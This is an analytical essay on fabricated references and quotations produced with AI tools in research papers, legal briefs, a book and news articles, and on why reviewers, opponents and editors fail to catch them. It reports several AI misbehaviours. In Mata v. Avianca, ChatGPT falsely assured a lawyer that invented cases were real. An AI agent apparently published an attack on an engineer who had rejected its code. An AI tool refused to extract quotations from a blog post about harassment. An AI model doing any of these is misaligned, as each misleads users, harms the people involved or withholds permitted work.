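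Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many fabrications screening removes, using nearly 31,000 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the fabrication rate in these manuscripts was 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones, although the moderators do not systematically audit reference lists. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references passed moderation.

They then followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to journal publication, and report that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. This is the closest thing to a direct measure of what peer review and editing remove, but it is rough, because authors may have cut some references for other reasons, and some of those that remained may be real works that no database lists.

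### Who cites invented works and who gets the credit

Fabricated references are most common in papers by inexperienced researchers and small teams. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained them had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newcomers find it harder to spot a nonexistent work because they know less of the literature. Larger teams also have more people who might notice a fabrication, although small teams may instead rely more on AI.

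Researchers who are falsely credited tend to be prominent. Zhao and colleagues compared the authors named in fabricated arXiv references with those named in real references from the same month and field. The names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely to match any researcher's publication record, which suggests that models often invent the authors as well as the title. When a name did match, the researcher had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the authors in the real references. The share of male names was also 6.4 percentage points higher.

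These figures are estimates because the method cannot identify individual fabrications. A made-up name can also match a real person's, especially if the name is common. To limit these coincidences, the researchers accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the named author's own work.

The preference for prominent authors could arise because models produce famous names more often. This looks more likely than the anchor explanation, in which famous names help fabrications survive checking, because the genuine references in the same papers also favour prominent authors. Checking cannot have caused that preference, since genuine references would pass whether or not their authors were famous.

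### A hundred fabrications at NeurIPS

Ansari gives the most detailed account of how anchors might get past reviewers, classifying the hundred fabricated references that GPTZero found at NeurIPS 2025 into five types. Each reference has a main type and a second type.

| Type | What it means | Main type | Second type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Fabrication | Nothing in the reference matches a real work | 66 | 1 |
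| Partial Attribute Corruption | Real and invented details are mixed | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier Hijacking | A working identifier leads to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder Hallucination | Template text remains, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic Hallucination | The title suits the topic, but no such work exists | 1 | 63 |

Ansari argues that each reference had several layers of plausibility, and that each layer defeats a different quick check. Ansari calls it a critical finding that all hundred references were "compound" in this way, and says this explains why reviewers missed them.

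The figure of 100% follows from the method, which assigned every reference a second type and so made every reference compound. The two labels in the most common combination also largely overlap. Of the 66 references labelled Total Fabrication, 50 had Semantic Hallucination as their second type, meaning that their titles were plausible but did not exist. A total fabrication has an invented title by definition, and a language model will nearly always invent one that suits the topic.

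The labels are uncertain. Ansari classified all hundred references alone over three days, so we don't know whether a second person would have agreed. Besides the "John Smith and Jane Doe" reference, at least two others labelled total fabrications contain a real element. One names ICASSP 2023, a real conference on signal processing. Another, a supposed paper on annotating videos, has a working arXiv identifier that leads to a different paper.

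Correcting these labels would increase the number of anchored fabrications, but a high share of anchored fabrications among those that pass review does not show that anchors helped them pass. Suppose authors submit 200 fabricated references, of which 160 are anchored and 40 are total fabrications. If reviewers catch none, 80% of those that remain are anchored. If reviewers catch half of each kind, 80 anchored and 20 total fabrications remain, and the share is still 80%. The share rises only if reviewers catch a larger proportion of the total fabrications than of the anchored ones. If they catch half of the anchored ones and 80% of the others, 80 and 8 remain, and the share is 91%. Telling these cases apart requires data on what authors submitted or what reviewers caught, and the study has neither.

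Plausibility also doesn't easily explain why the two references with template text escaped detection. One ended with a note that the URL or arXiv identifier was "to be updated".

Another case suggests that copying plays a part. A NeurIPS paper cited an invented paper called "Neuralrgb-d". Other researchers had already cited it in the first version of a preprint and later corrected the reference. Ansari proposes that a language model learned the false reference from the preprint, but the NeurIPS authors could equally have copied it themselves, as others did with the wrong title for AugMix.

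### Absent checks and failed checks

There is fairly strong evidence that references often go unchecked. Besides the template text at NeurIPS, Sakai and colleagues found a paper in the main programme of a leading 2025 conference that cited "Y. Zhang and Others" with an arXiv identifier ending in 12345. Denny and colleagues found a published reference that gave its author as "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly". Andrew Luxton-Reilly is a real researcher who co-wrote their study, but anyone who read the entry closely would have noticed something wrong with the name.

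Reviewers may have noticed such entries and assumed the authors would correct them. Authors can also change their references after acceptance, so reviewers may never have seen some of the entries the audits found. These possibilities do not explain every case. Ansari reports that GPTZero found more than fifty fabricated references in papers still under review for ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference, and that some of those papers had average reviewer scores of 8 out of 10.

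Reviewers also say they would act on incorrect or fake references if they noticed them, yet one of the accepted NeurIPS papers had thirteen. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 56 of 94 researchers said they would immediately reject a paper with more than five such references, and the rest said they would ask for an explanation.

Even reviewers who do some checking would miss most fabrications, because there are so many references to check. The papers that Sakai and colleagues examined had 42 references on average, and about two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious ones. Suppose a paper has four reviewers and one fabricated reference among 42. A third of reviewers look for whether papers exist, as in the survey, and each of these looks up three references at random. The chance that anyone looks up the fabricated one is

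1 − (1 − 1/3 × 3/42)⁴ ≈ 9%

The number three is a guess, but checking is so rare that the fabrication goes undetected about 91% of the time even if every look-up exposes it. If half of the reviewers who looked it up missed the fabrication because of its anchor, that figure would rise only to about 95%.

Reviewers probably look up a reference more often when it seems odd, and a real name in the right field could make a fabrication seem less odd. This is the most plausible way for an anchor to help a fabrication escape detection when checking is rare, but nobody has measured it in peer review.

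There is much less evidence of checks that were made but failed. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) describe the most telling case, in which a conference chair was faced with an invented paper under the chair's own name and had to consult their own publication record to be sure they had not written it. Researchers are the people best placed to recognise their own work, so other reviewers who rely on recognising names and titles would presumably do worse. The problem may also be common, since false credit tends to go to people with long publication lists, who are the least likely to remember every paper.

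But this fabrication was caught. The chair could not tell from memory that it was false, because it was anchored to a real name, but a look-up showed that it was. The name may even have helped to expose it, since it gave the chair a personal reason to look twice.

Working links could also mislead reviewers. Half of the thirty reviewers surveyed said they click on a DOI at least occasionally, and Ansari classed a third of the NeurIPS references as having an identifier that leads to the wrong paper. A reviewer who clicked on one and saw a real paper might have looked no further. This is plausible, but there is no record of a reviewer doing so.

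The preprints that Zhao and colleagues followed to publication could provide better evidence. Researchers could confirm by hand which unmatched references are fabricated, then compare how often those that name real authors and those that do not reach the published version. Similar survival rates would suggest that reviewers and editors seldom look at either kind. A higher rate for fabrications that name real authors would be the first direct sign that such anchors help them through peer review, although corrections by the preprints' own authors would also affect the result.

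## Invented cases and false quotations in court filings

Lawyers have more to gain than peer reviewers from finding a false reference, because they can use one in an opponent's brief to win the argument. Legal citations are also easy to check. American lawyers usually cite a decision by its place in a reporter, a published series of court decisions, so "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*. Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial databases, hold nearly every decision published this way. A lawyer who looks up an invented case will usually find a different case at that page, which leaves much less room for doubt than a failed search for a scholarly paper, where the database may have a gap.

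The databases can also show that a quotation has no source. In April 2025, a Delaware court searched Westlaw for some suspicious quotations in a litigant's motion and did not find them in any federal or state case, according to *Robo-Counsel* (2025) by the law firm Skadden.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. His firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, and the service it used gave limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

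Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, set out what followed. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue his point, and it did so without naming any cases. He then told it to "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and it supplied summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. The lawyers eventually admitted that six were invented. Three of these supposedly came from federal courts, and Castel traced their parts. (A docket number is a court's own file number for a case.)

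| Invented opinion | Judges named | Real case with that docket number | Real case at that page |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* | Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham, as a panel of the Eleventh Circuit | *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* | *J.D. v. Azar*, from the D.C. Circuit |
| *Miller v. United Airlines* | Parker, McLaughlin and Jacobs, as a panel of the Second Circuit | *Vitale v. First Fidelity*, heard by three other judges | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, from the Third Circuit |
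| *Petersen v. Iran Air* | Walton, of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. | *Cummins-Allison v. Kappos*, before another judge | *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, by a third judge |

All seven judges are real. Higginbotham belongs to the Fifth Circuit, but he sometimes sits on the Eleventh, as his colleague Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod points out in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated* (2026), so even placing him there was not absurd. The text of the opinions was much less convincing. *Varghese* starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese and becomes a claim by Anish Varghese over an airline's refusal to let him board. *Petersen* confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as a precedent.

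Schwartz searched for *Varghese*, could not find it and cited it anyway, telling himself that it might be unpublished or hard to get. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that they were real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May 2023 he presented these answers as assurances that had misled him. In June he said that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, and that the answers had confirmed his suspicions.

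Schwartz also came close to the anchor explanation in his June statement, saying he could not fathom that ChatGPT had invented cases with proper captions, judges from the right places and detailed facts. This is weak evidence, because he was facing sanctions and Castel did not believe his account of when he realised the truth. Schwartz also testified that he had never thought the website could make up a case. If so, he would probably have accepted an opinion by an invented judge too. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing, had not read any of the cases in it.

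Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. Castel could not find them either, and ordered Mata's lawyers, who then submitted the excerpts from ChatGPT, to produce copies. Mata's lawyers conceded only that they could not find one case that *Varghese* cited. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk then confirmed that *Varghese* was not a real decision of that court. Mata's lawyers admitted the truth in late May, and Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to each judge named as the author of an invented opinion.

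The real names did not slow down Avianca's lawyers, who simply looked for the cases. The fabrication survived for two months mainly because the lawyers who had filed it would not accept what the checks showed.

### A reader's reaction before checking

Schwartz described his reaction after the fact and under threat of punishment, so Michael Wilner is a better witness. Wilner, a retired judge, served as special master (a person a court appoints to handle part of a case) in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025). He wrote in his order that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities cited in one side's brief, looked them up to learn more, and found that they did not exist. He also wrote that he had almost put the false material into an order. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases were invented. Wilner ordered the law firms responsible to pay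 $31,100.

Wilner's account shows that an experienced legal reader can find invented authorities convincing. It cannot show how much of the effect came from the real names rather than from a well-made argument, since he had no version without those names to compare. He looked the cases up because they had impressed him, which complicates the idea that a credible reference discourages checking. A judge who means to rely on a decision has to read it, whereas a peer reviewer can approve a paper without reading its references.

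Some judges have not checked citations in time. *Commit or Abstain?*, an October 2026 paper on AI and missing legal authority, notes that the documented cases now include judges' orders. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order.

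In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers had pointed out that the opinion misstated the outcomes of several real cases and quoted words that the cited decisions did not contain. Neals later told Senator Charles Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission. The errors came to light because CorMedix had lost the ruling, which gave its lawyers a reason to read the cited decisions.

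### Real cases with invented contents

A fabricated citation can be based on a real case. In one English lawsuit, the claimant cited a 2018 Court of Appeal decision in *Chapman v Tameside Hospital*. According to *The case of the fake cases*, by the law firm Leathes Prior, the two parties had litigated in Bolton County Court in 2016, but the appeal never happened. Searching for the appeal itself would have exposed the fabrication, but a search for the parties' names might have seemed to confirm the citation.

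False quotations attributed to real decisions are harder to catch than invented cases, because anyone who looks up the citation will find a real decision. The best-known example is *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in September 2025. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, though all but a few of the cited cases existed. The lawyer said that he had written the drafts himself, asked ChatGPT to improve them and used other AI tools to check for errors. He had not read the resulting text before filing it.

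The court fined him $10,000 but refused to compensate the other side. The opposing lawyers had not reported the false quotations, and seem to have learned of them only when the court raised the matter. They had good reason to check the quotations and a database to check them in, but they either did not check or did not notice the problem.

The Fifth Circuit decided a similar case, *Fletcher*, in February 2026. The court found sixteen fabricated quotations in a reply brief, fifteen credited to real decisions and one to the opponent's brief. It also found five other misrepresentations, including a claim that an earlier court had reversed a penalty which that court had upheld. The lawyer blamed summaries in public databases, but the judges checked those summaries, found none of the quotations, and fined her $2,500.

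Some of the sixteen quotations were legal commonplaces, such as the statement that due process requires notice and a hearing before sanctions. A quotation like that is unlikely to attract attention, because neither side disputes the point.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, correcting a brief made its errors harder to find. The plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants reported that it contained invented citations, quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, filed a corrected version the next day. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that he had removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law.

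For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* as saying that company directors and others in positions of trust almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company. Will could not find that idea in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. A text search would have exposed the sentence when it was in quotation marks, but once they were removed, someone had to read the decision to catch the error.

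In a letter of 29 January, Rollo's side also defended the citations by insisting that the authorities "are real" and supported the argument. *Perconti* is a real case, but it did not support the argument.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, the search tool he had used on the brief. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In her opinion of 13 November 2026, Will fined him $2,500 for failing to verify the brief but did not penalise the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, 2026).

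Other lawyers have made similar corrections. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case from December 2025, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that had depended on them. The judge called it a coverup, according to the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026). In Nevada, the opposing side spent much of a brief describing the errors in a motion, but the amended motion still cited a case that did not exist and a real one that did not address the point. Masnick (2026), in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, quotes the judge's finding that an important part of the argument depended on these two cases. A new lawyer for the same side later conceded that he could find no Nevada law to support that part.

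### Opponents and peer reviewers

Opponents found the errors within two weeks in *Mata* and five days in *Leiske*. Peer review missed the fabricated references at NeurIPS and apparently failed to remove most of those in the biology preprints that Zhao and colleagues followed. The contrast suggests that fabrications anchored to real names are found quickly once someone has a reason to look them up.

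But the comparison is uneven because the NeurIPS audit found fabrications that everyone had missed, while court records mostly contain those that somebody caught. Nobody knows what share of false citations opponents catch. *Noland* shows that they can miss false quotations even in a brief where most of the quotations are false.

Courts also have a second check that peer review lacks. If the opponent misses an error, the judge or a law clerk may find it when they read the cited decision to see whether it supports a ruling. The errors in *Lacey*, and apparently those in *Noland*, were found this way.

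The court evidence on wholly invented cases favours the rival explanation, that nobody was checking, since simple searches exposed *Varghese* and the authorities in *Lacey*. The anchor has a clearer role when a real case is given invented contents, because an opponent who looks up *Perconti* will find it and may stop there. But no one recorded what the opposing lawyers in *Noland* looked up, so they may have stopped after finding a real case or may not have looked at all.

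### Whether the errors are becoming harder to find

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept a public database of such decisions since April 2025. It had 149 entries that June and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* reports 2,203 entries by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In the spring, Charlotin thought the rate had levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, according to *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. The October total is consistent with roughly that pace.

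Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It omits false citations that no court noticed, and many of its entries record only a warning. By Vaquill AI's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

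Charlotin sorts the errors into types, and one filing can contain several. The entry for *Mata* lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Invented cases were still the most common type in 2025. Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a personal data project, calculated that 91% of 342 American entries up to October 2025 involved invented cases or citations. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also ranked fabricated citations first up to mid-December 2025, and listed misrepresented precedents and false quotations as other frequent types. There seems to be no published breakdown for 2026.

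Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. She gave no figures, but there are reasons to expect such a shift. Lawyers who have heard of *Mata* may check only that a case exists, which would catch invented cases but miss false quotations and misstated law. Models have also improved at naming real cases, though not steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

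Those rates do not cover false quotations or misdescribed holdings (what a court decided), so they cannot show whether the mix of errors has changed. Newer models also cite more cases per document and choose less familiar ones. The typical case that GPT-3.5 named had more than 500 later citations, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. A judge is less likely to know an obscure case well enough to notice a wrong description of it.

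Reporting habits could hide a shift or create the appearance of one. Volunteers help Charlotin find decisions by setting alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases" and "nonexistent cases", according to a press article that the blogger Kip Currier quotes. Those alerts tend to miss rulings about a single altered quotation, so the database may undercount subtler errors.

On the other hand, judges who have learned to suspect AI may read quotations more closely. Suppose lawyers file 100 invented cases and 100 false descriptions of real cases every year. If courts catch 80 and 10 of them in the first year, then catch 80 and 30 in the second, false descriptions rise from 11% to 27% of the known errors, although lawyers filed the same number of each. Courts may also blame AI for mistakes that people made. When Liu and colleagues ran their checking software on briefs written before language models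 were in use, it found several citation errors.

eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth in the total, because it should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. The argument has some force, but few people reread old briefs once a case is over, and an old error enters the database only if a court has ruled on it.

Errors in court filings have probably shifted towards ones that pass a check that the cited source exists, but this is unproven. To test it, someone would need to take a random sample of briefs from each year, including some from before 2022, and check every citation and quotation in the same way.

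### What legal checkers test

Lawyers traditionally use Shepard's on LexisNexis and KeyCite on Westlaw to check whether later courts have overturned or criticised a decision. They must first find the decision, so this also checks that it exists. Both companies sell newer tools that compare the quotations in a brief with the text of the cited opinions. Those tools would flag most of the quotations in *Noland* but not the corrected sentence about *Perconti*, which had no quotation marks. No one seems to have independently measured how well these quotation checkers work.

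Liu and colleagues measured how well general AI models check legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and put errors into half of them. They also added 300 model-written descriptions of holdings, most of them false. GPT-5 with search tools performed best, taking an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

| Error | What the checker must do | Share GPT-5 caught |
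|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | Look up the citation | Most (no exact figure reported with the main results) |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | Compare the two | Most (likewise) |
| Wrong page within the right case | Find the passage on the cited page | 52.8% |
| One or two words of a quotation changed | Compare it with the opinion | 95.2% |
| Case does not support the claim | Read the opinion and judge | 83.2% |

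Page errors were difficult partly because free sources often lack page numbers. The result for quotations is encouraging because the changes were small and kept the meaning, whereas the sentences in *Fletcher* were invented outright.

False alarms are the main weakness. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which also falls when a checker flags sound citations, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that only about 41% of its warnings were right. About a quarter of the test citations were bad. Most briefs contain a much smaller share, so an even smaller share of the warnings would be right in ordinary use. This result supports the premise that software flags too many good references, though it comes from a general model rather than a commercial product.

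Some real decisions are available only behind a paywall, so a checker that can search only free collections cannot always distinguish them from invented cases. People without lawyers have the same difficulty.

Charlotin offers his own checker, PelAIkan. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas case from January 2026, the court had not established whether the brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin reports that PelAIkan found at least two, along with several misrepresentations. This suggests that software can find errors a court has not examined, but it is one example from the tool's developer.

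Lawyers can also wrongly treat a legal research tool as a check on accuracy. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a preregistered evaluation in which commercial research tools, some advertised as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. These tools retrieve real documents before they answer, so a lawyer may follow a link to a real decision and assume the description beside it is accurate.

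## Invented quotations from real people in books and news

A court decision has a published text, so anyone who doubts a quotation from one can search for the words. But there is no complete record of what a journalist or politician has said in interviews, podcasts, speeches and private conversations. If a search for a quotation finds nothing, the words may be invented, or the speaker may have said them somewhere that nobody transcribed.

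A quotation that names its source is easier to test, because a checker can look for the words there. But a quotation missing from the named source could still be genuine and come from somewhere else.

The surest check is to ask the speaker, though the answer depends on memory and honesty. In March 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC published an analysis of blog posts by one of its former editors. According to The Irish Times (2026), seven people he had quoted confirmed that they had not made the statements in the publications he named or, as far as they could remember, anywhere else. Euronews (2026) reported only that they confirmed never having made the statements, which nobody can establish from memory. A politician may also have a reason to disown a remark, and some speakers are dead or anonymous. Speakers who do not exist, such as the imaginary EFF experts, are much easier to expose because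 an employer knows its own staff.

### *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe, came out on 12 May 2026. Five days later Ben Mullin, a media reporter at *The New York Times*, asked him for the source of a quotation the book credited to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The newspaper then found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the parts of the book it reviewed. The Miami Herald also ran the newspaper's 19 May report, under the title *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*.

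Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 faulty quotations in total in his *Fortune* article, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*. Harbinger (2026) gives about 20 in *Steven Rosenbaum*, the notes to a podcast interview. The lower figure counts only fabricated quotations, so it may leave out genuine ones attributed to the wrong source.

The *Times* described quotations from four named people, and each was wrong in a different way.

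Rosenbaum quoted the technology journalist Kara Swisher as writing that an advanced language model is like a mirror that reflects our own morality. Swisher told the newspaper that she had never said it and complained that it made her sound stuffy.

The book credited two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made*, by Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University. Neither appears in her book, and Barrett also rejected the ideas in them. One began "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth", but in her view emotions are not reactions at all.

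Lee McIntyre, a research fellow at Boston University, had used the phrase "a form of ideological supremacy". He did not remember saying the rest of the quotation attributed to him, about displacing truth "as a societal value". He said the ideas in the passages the *Times* showed him agreed with his work.

Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, did say the words credited to her, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in her book *Artificial Unintelligence*.

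These answers show how much an expert reader could have noticed. A reader who knew Barrett's theory of emotion well might have questioned a sentence that contradicted it. Knowing McIntyre's work would not have helped, and might have made the invented half of his quotation seem more familiar. Even the person quoted could not always tell what had gone wrong. Broussard told the *Times* that her quotation looked like either an AI hallucination or a misattribution, and only the record of the interview showed which it was.

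The book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and Harbinger's notes say that some 30 people worked on it. Rosenbaum writes that editors and proofreaders challenged citations. It is less clear that they compared quotations with their sources. Suppose the book contained 400 quotations, one for each of its roughly 400 citations, and an editor compared 20 of them, chosen at random, with the originals. The chance of picking at least one of the 26 bad ones is

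1 − (374/400 × 373/399 × … × 355/381) ≈ 75%

With 40 quotations, it is about 94%. The 400 is a guess, but it suggests that the editors either checked few quotations against their sources or did their checking before the false ones entered the text.

The second possibility is plausible because Rosenbaum blames the editing. He says that AI tools "fixed" some quotations during 15 months of revision. If so, an editor could have approved an accurate quotation and not checked it again after a tool changed it. A check would have to come after the last edit to catch such changes.

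This explanation fits McIntyre's quotation, which starts with his own words and ends with someone else's. It may also fit Swisher's, since Rosenbaum says that the revised edition quotes her correctly and that she confirmed the wording. It fits the other two less well, because Broussard's words had not changed, and Barrett described the quotations attributed to her as wrong, not as garbled versions of something she had written.

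A chatbot may also have invented quotations during research, so that they were already false when they entered the manuscript. In his first statement to the *Times*, Rosenbaum said he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research and writing as well as editing. He also knew how easily a chatbot could produce false quotations. In an interview published on the day the book came out, he described giving ChatGPT a transcript, asking for five good quotes and getting some that were not in it (Lasica (2026), in *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*).

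Rosenbaum writes that dead links, false DOIs and quotations with no source were easy to catch, while some of the errors that "read cleanly" got through. His account resembles the anchor explanation, but a sentence can read cleanly whoever it is attributed to, so a polished remark from an invented professor might have survived just as well.

The clearer reason the fabrications escaped notice, as with *Perconti*, was that some of the named sources were real. Only a search of the text of *How Emotions Are Made* would have shown that the quotations credited to it were invented.

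### Summaries printed as speech

In several newsroom cases from 2026, text that a language model had written as a summary, or that a journalist had taken for a summary, ended up in quotation marks.

The simplest case happened at the technology site Ars Technica. Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, was writing about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. An AI agent had apparently published an attack on Shambaugh after he rejected its code. Edwards tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog post about the episode, but the tool refused because the post described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and mistook a paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. Edwards was in bed with a fever and did not check the quotations against the post.

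Ars Technica published the article on 13 February. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words attributed to him (Dupré, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*). Ars Technica withdrew the article two days after publishing it, and its editor-in-chief confirmed in a note that an AI tool had generated the quotations (TheWrap, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, 2026). The site later fired the reporter, Edwards.

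Nobody needed to ask Shambaugh anything to catch this error. The source was one public web page, and Edwards had already copied its text.

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such incidents in the trade publication Press Gazette, includes a case in which the reporter had much less to compare. In April *The New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as telling "turncoats" who had left his party to resign their seats that night. The reporter had used an AI tool to find his latest public remarks. According to the newspaper, the tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like quotations transcribed from it.

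Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, reports that a reader named Iris looked up the speeches Poilievre had given in March, could not find the quoted words, and asked the reporter about them on Bluesky the day after publication. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May, more than two weeks later, and blamed the delay on the reporter not using Bluesky regularly.

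The *Times* called the false quotation an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views. If so, the summary was loose, at least compared with the speech the newspaper now quotes. In that speech, Poilievre says constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties. He does not use the word "turncoats" or tell anyone to resign.

Tobitt's list also includes Peter Vandermeersch, the former editor whose blog posts NRC analysed. He had run the Irish arm of Mediahuis, the publishing group that owns NRC, and was the group's fellow in journalism and society. The journalist Menno van den Bos found that 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts contained quotations missing from the articles and studies he cited for them.

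Vandermeersch said he had asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Gemini to summarise reports and had trusted the summaries. He said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. He also admitted noticing false quotations in two of his articles late in 2025 and not correcting them. Mediahuis suspended him.

One of the people he misquoted disputes that account. *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, discusses a post in which he quoted eight people from the magazine's special issue on the future of journalism. The article's writer, one of the eight, says none of the quotations appeared anywhere in the issue, so there was nothing to paraphrase. The writer spent some time searching for the supposed remark about "immersive knowledge". Google's AI summary suggested a speech by someone else, which quoted the writer on another subject.

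The dispute matters because admitting to a paraphrase is less serious than admitting to an invention. Anyone with the source can check whether the quotation is a paraphrase. If the source expresses the same idea in different words, the writer wrongly added quotation marks. Otherwise, the model made the idea up or took it from somewhere else.

A model can also invent quotations when it isn't given the source. A journalist at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article, but the article was missing from the input and the tool made up the results. *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist.

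A reader exposed the error in Poilievre's case, a subject of the story exposed those in Shambaugh's, and two outside journalists exposed those in Vandermeersch's and Rosenbaum's. Editors may catch other false quotations before publication, but these seldom make the news. Tobitt records one exception. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at *The Local* in Toronto, had accepted a pitch from a freelancer named Victoria Goldiee, who claimed to have already done several interviews. He began to doubt that she lived in Toronto, so he contacted a doctor she said she had interviewed. The doctor denied ever having spoken to her.

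Hune-Brown then contacted people quoted in her published work, who also denied having spoken to her, and four publications took down articles. The publications' editors could have made the same calls. Hune-Brown was prompted to call by oddities in her career rather than by anything in the quotations.

### Altered, moved and invented words

Shambaugh's, Broussard's and Barrett's quotations need different checks. The table adds McIntyre's, which mixes real and invented words.

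| What happened to the words | Example | What a search for the exact words finds | What the speaker can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone put a paraphrase in quotation marks | Shambaugh in Ars Technica | Nothing, although the source contains the idea | "I meant something like that, but those aren't my words" |
| Someone gave genuine words the wrong source | Broussard's radio remark, credited to her book | The true source, if a transcript exists | May recognise the words but not the occasion |
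| Someone added invented words to real ones | McIntyre on displacing truth | The real part only | Can reject the added phrase |
| Someone invented the whole quotation | Barrett on emotions and truth | Nothing | Can reject both the words and the idea |

Crediting one person's words to another is a variant of Broussard's case. If Rosenbaum had credited Broussard's remark to McIntyre, the same search would have led to her interview, while asking McIntyre would have shown only that the words were not his.

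In September 2026, the magazine *Science* removed an article after learning that its author had impersonated Caroline Williams, a real science journalist, and seemingly used AI to write it. Two of the quotations had appeared in earlier stories by other writers. The people quoted may well have said those words, so if an editor had asked them, "Did you say this?", they could have honestly said yes. The editor would have needed to ask whether they had said it to this reporter, and even that might not have exposed the author, who had emailed sources for the piece while posing as Williams.

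### Imitations and famous names

The people Rosenbaum misquoted could compare the false quotations with what they had said and thought. Ordinary readers have only a rough sense of how a public figure talks, and a good imitation may match that sense better than a real quotation does.

In *Large Language Models Can Impersonate Politicians and Other Public Figures*, Herbold and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer questions from a broadcast British debate programme in the style of the people who had appeared on it. A cross-section of the British public judged the imitations more authentic and more relevant than those people's real answers.

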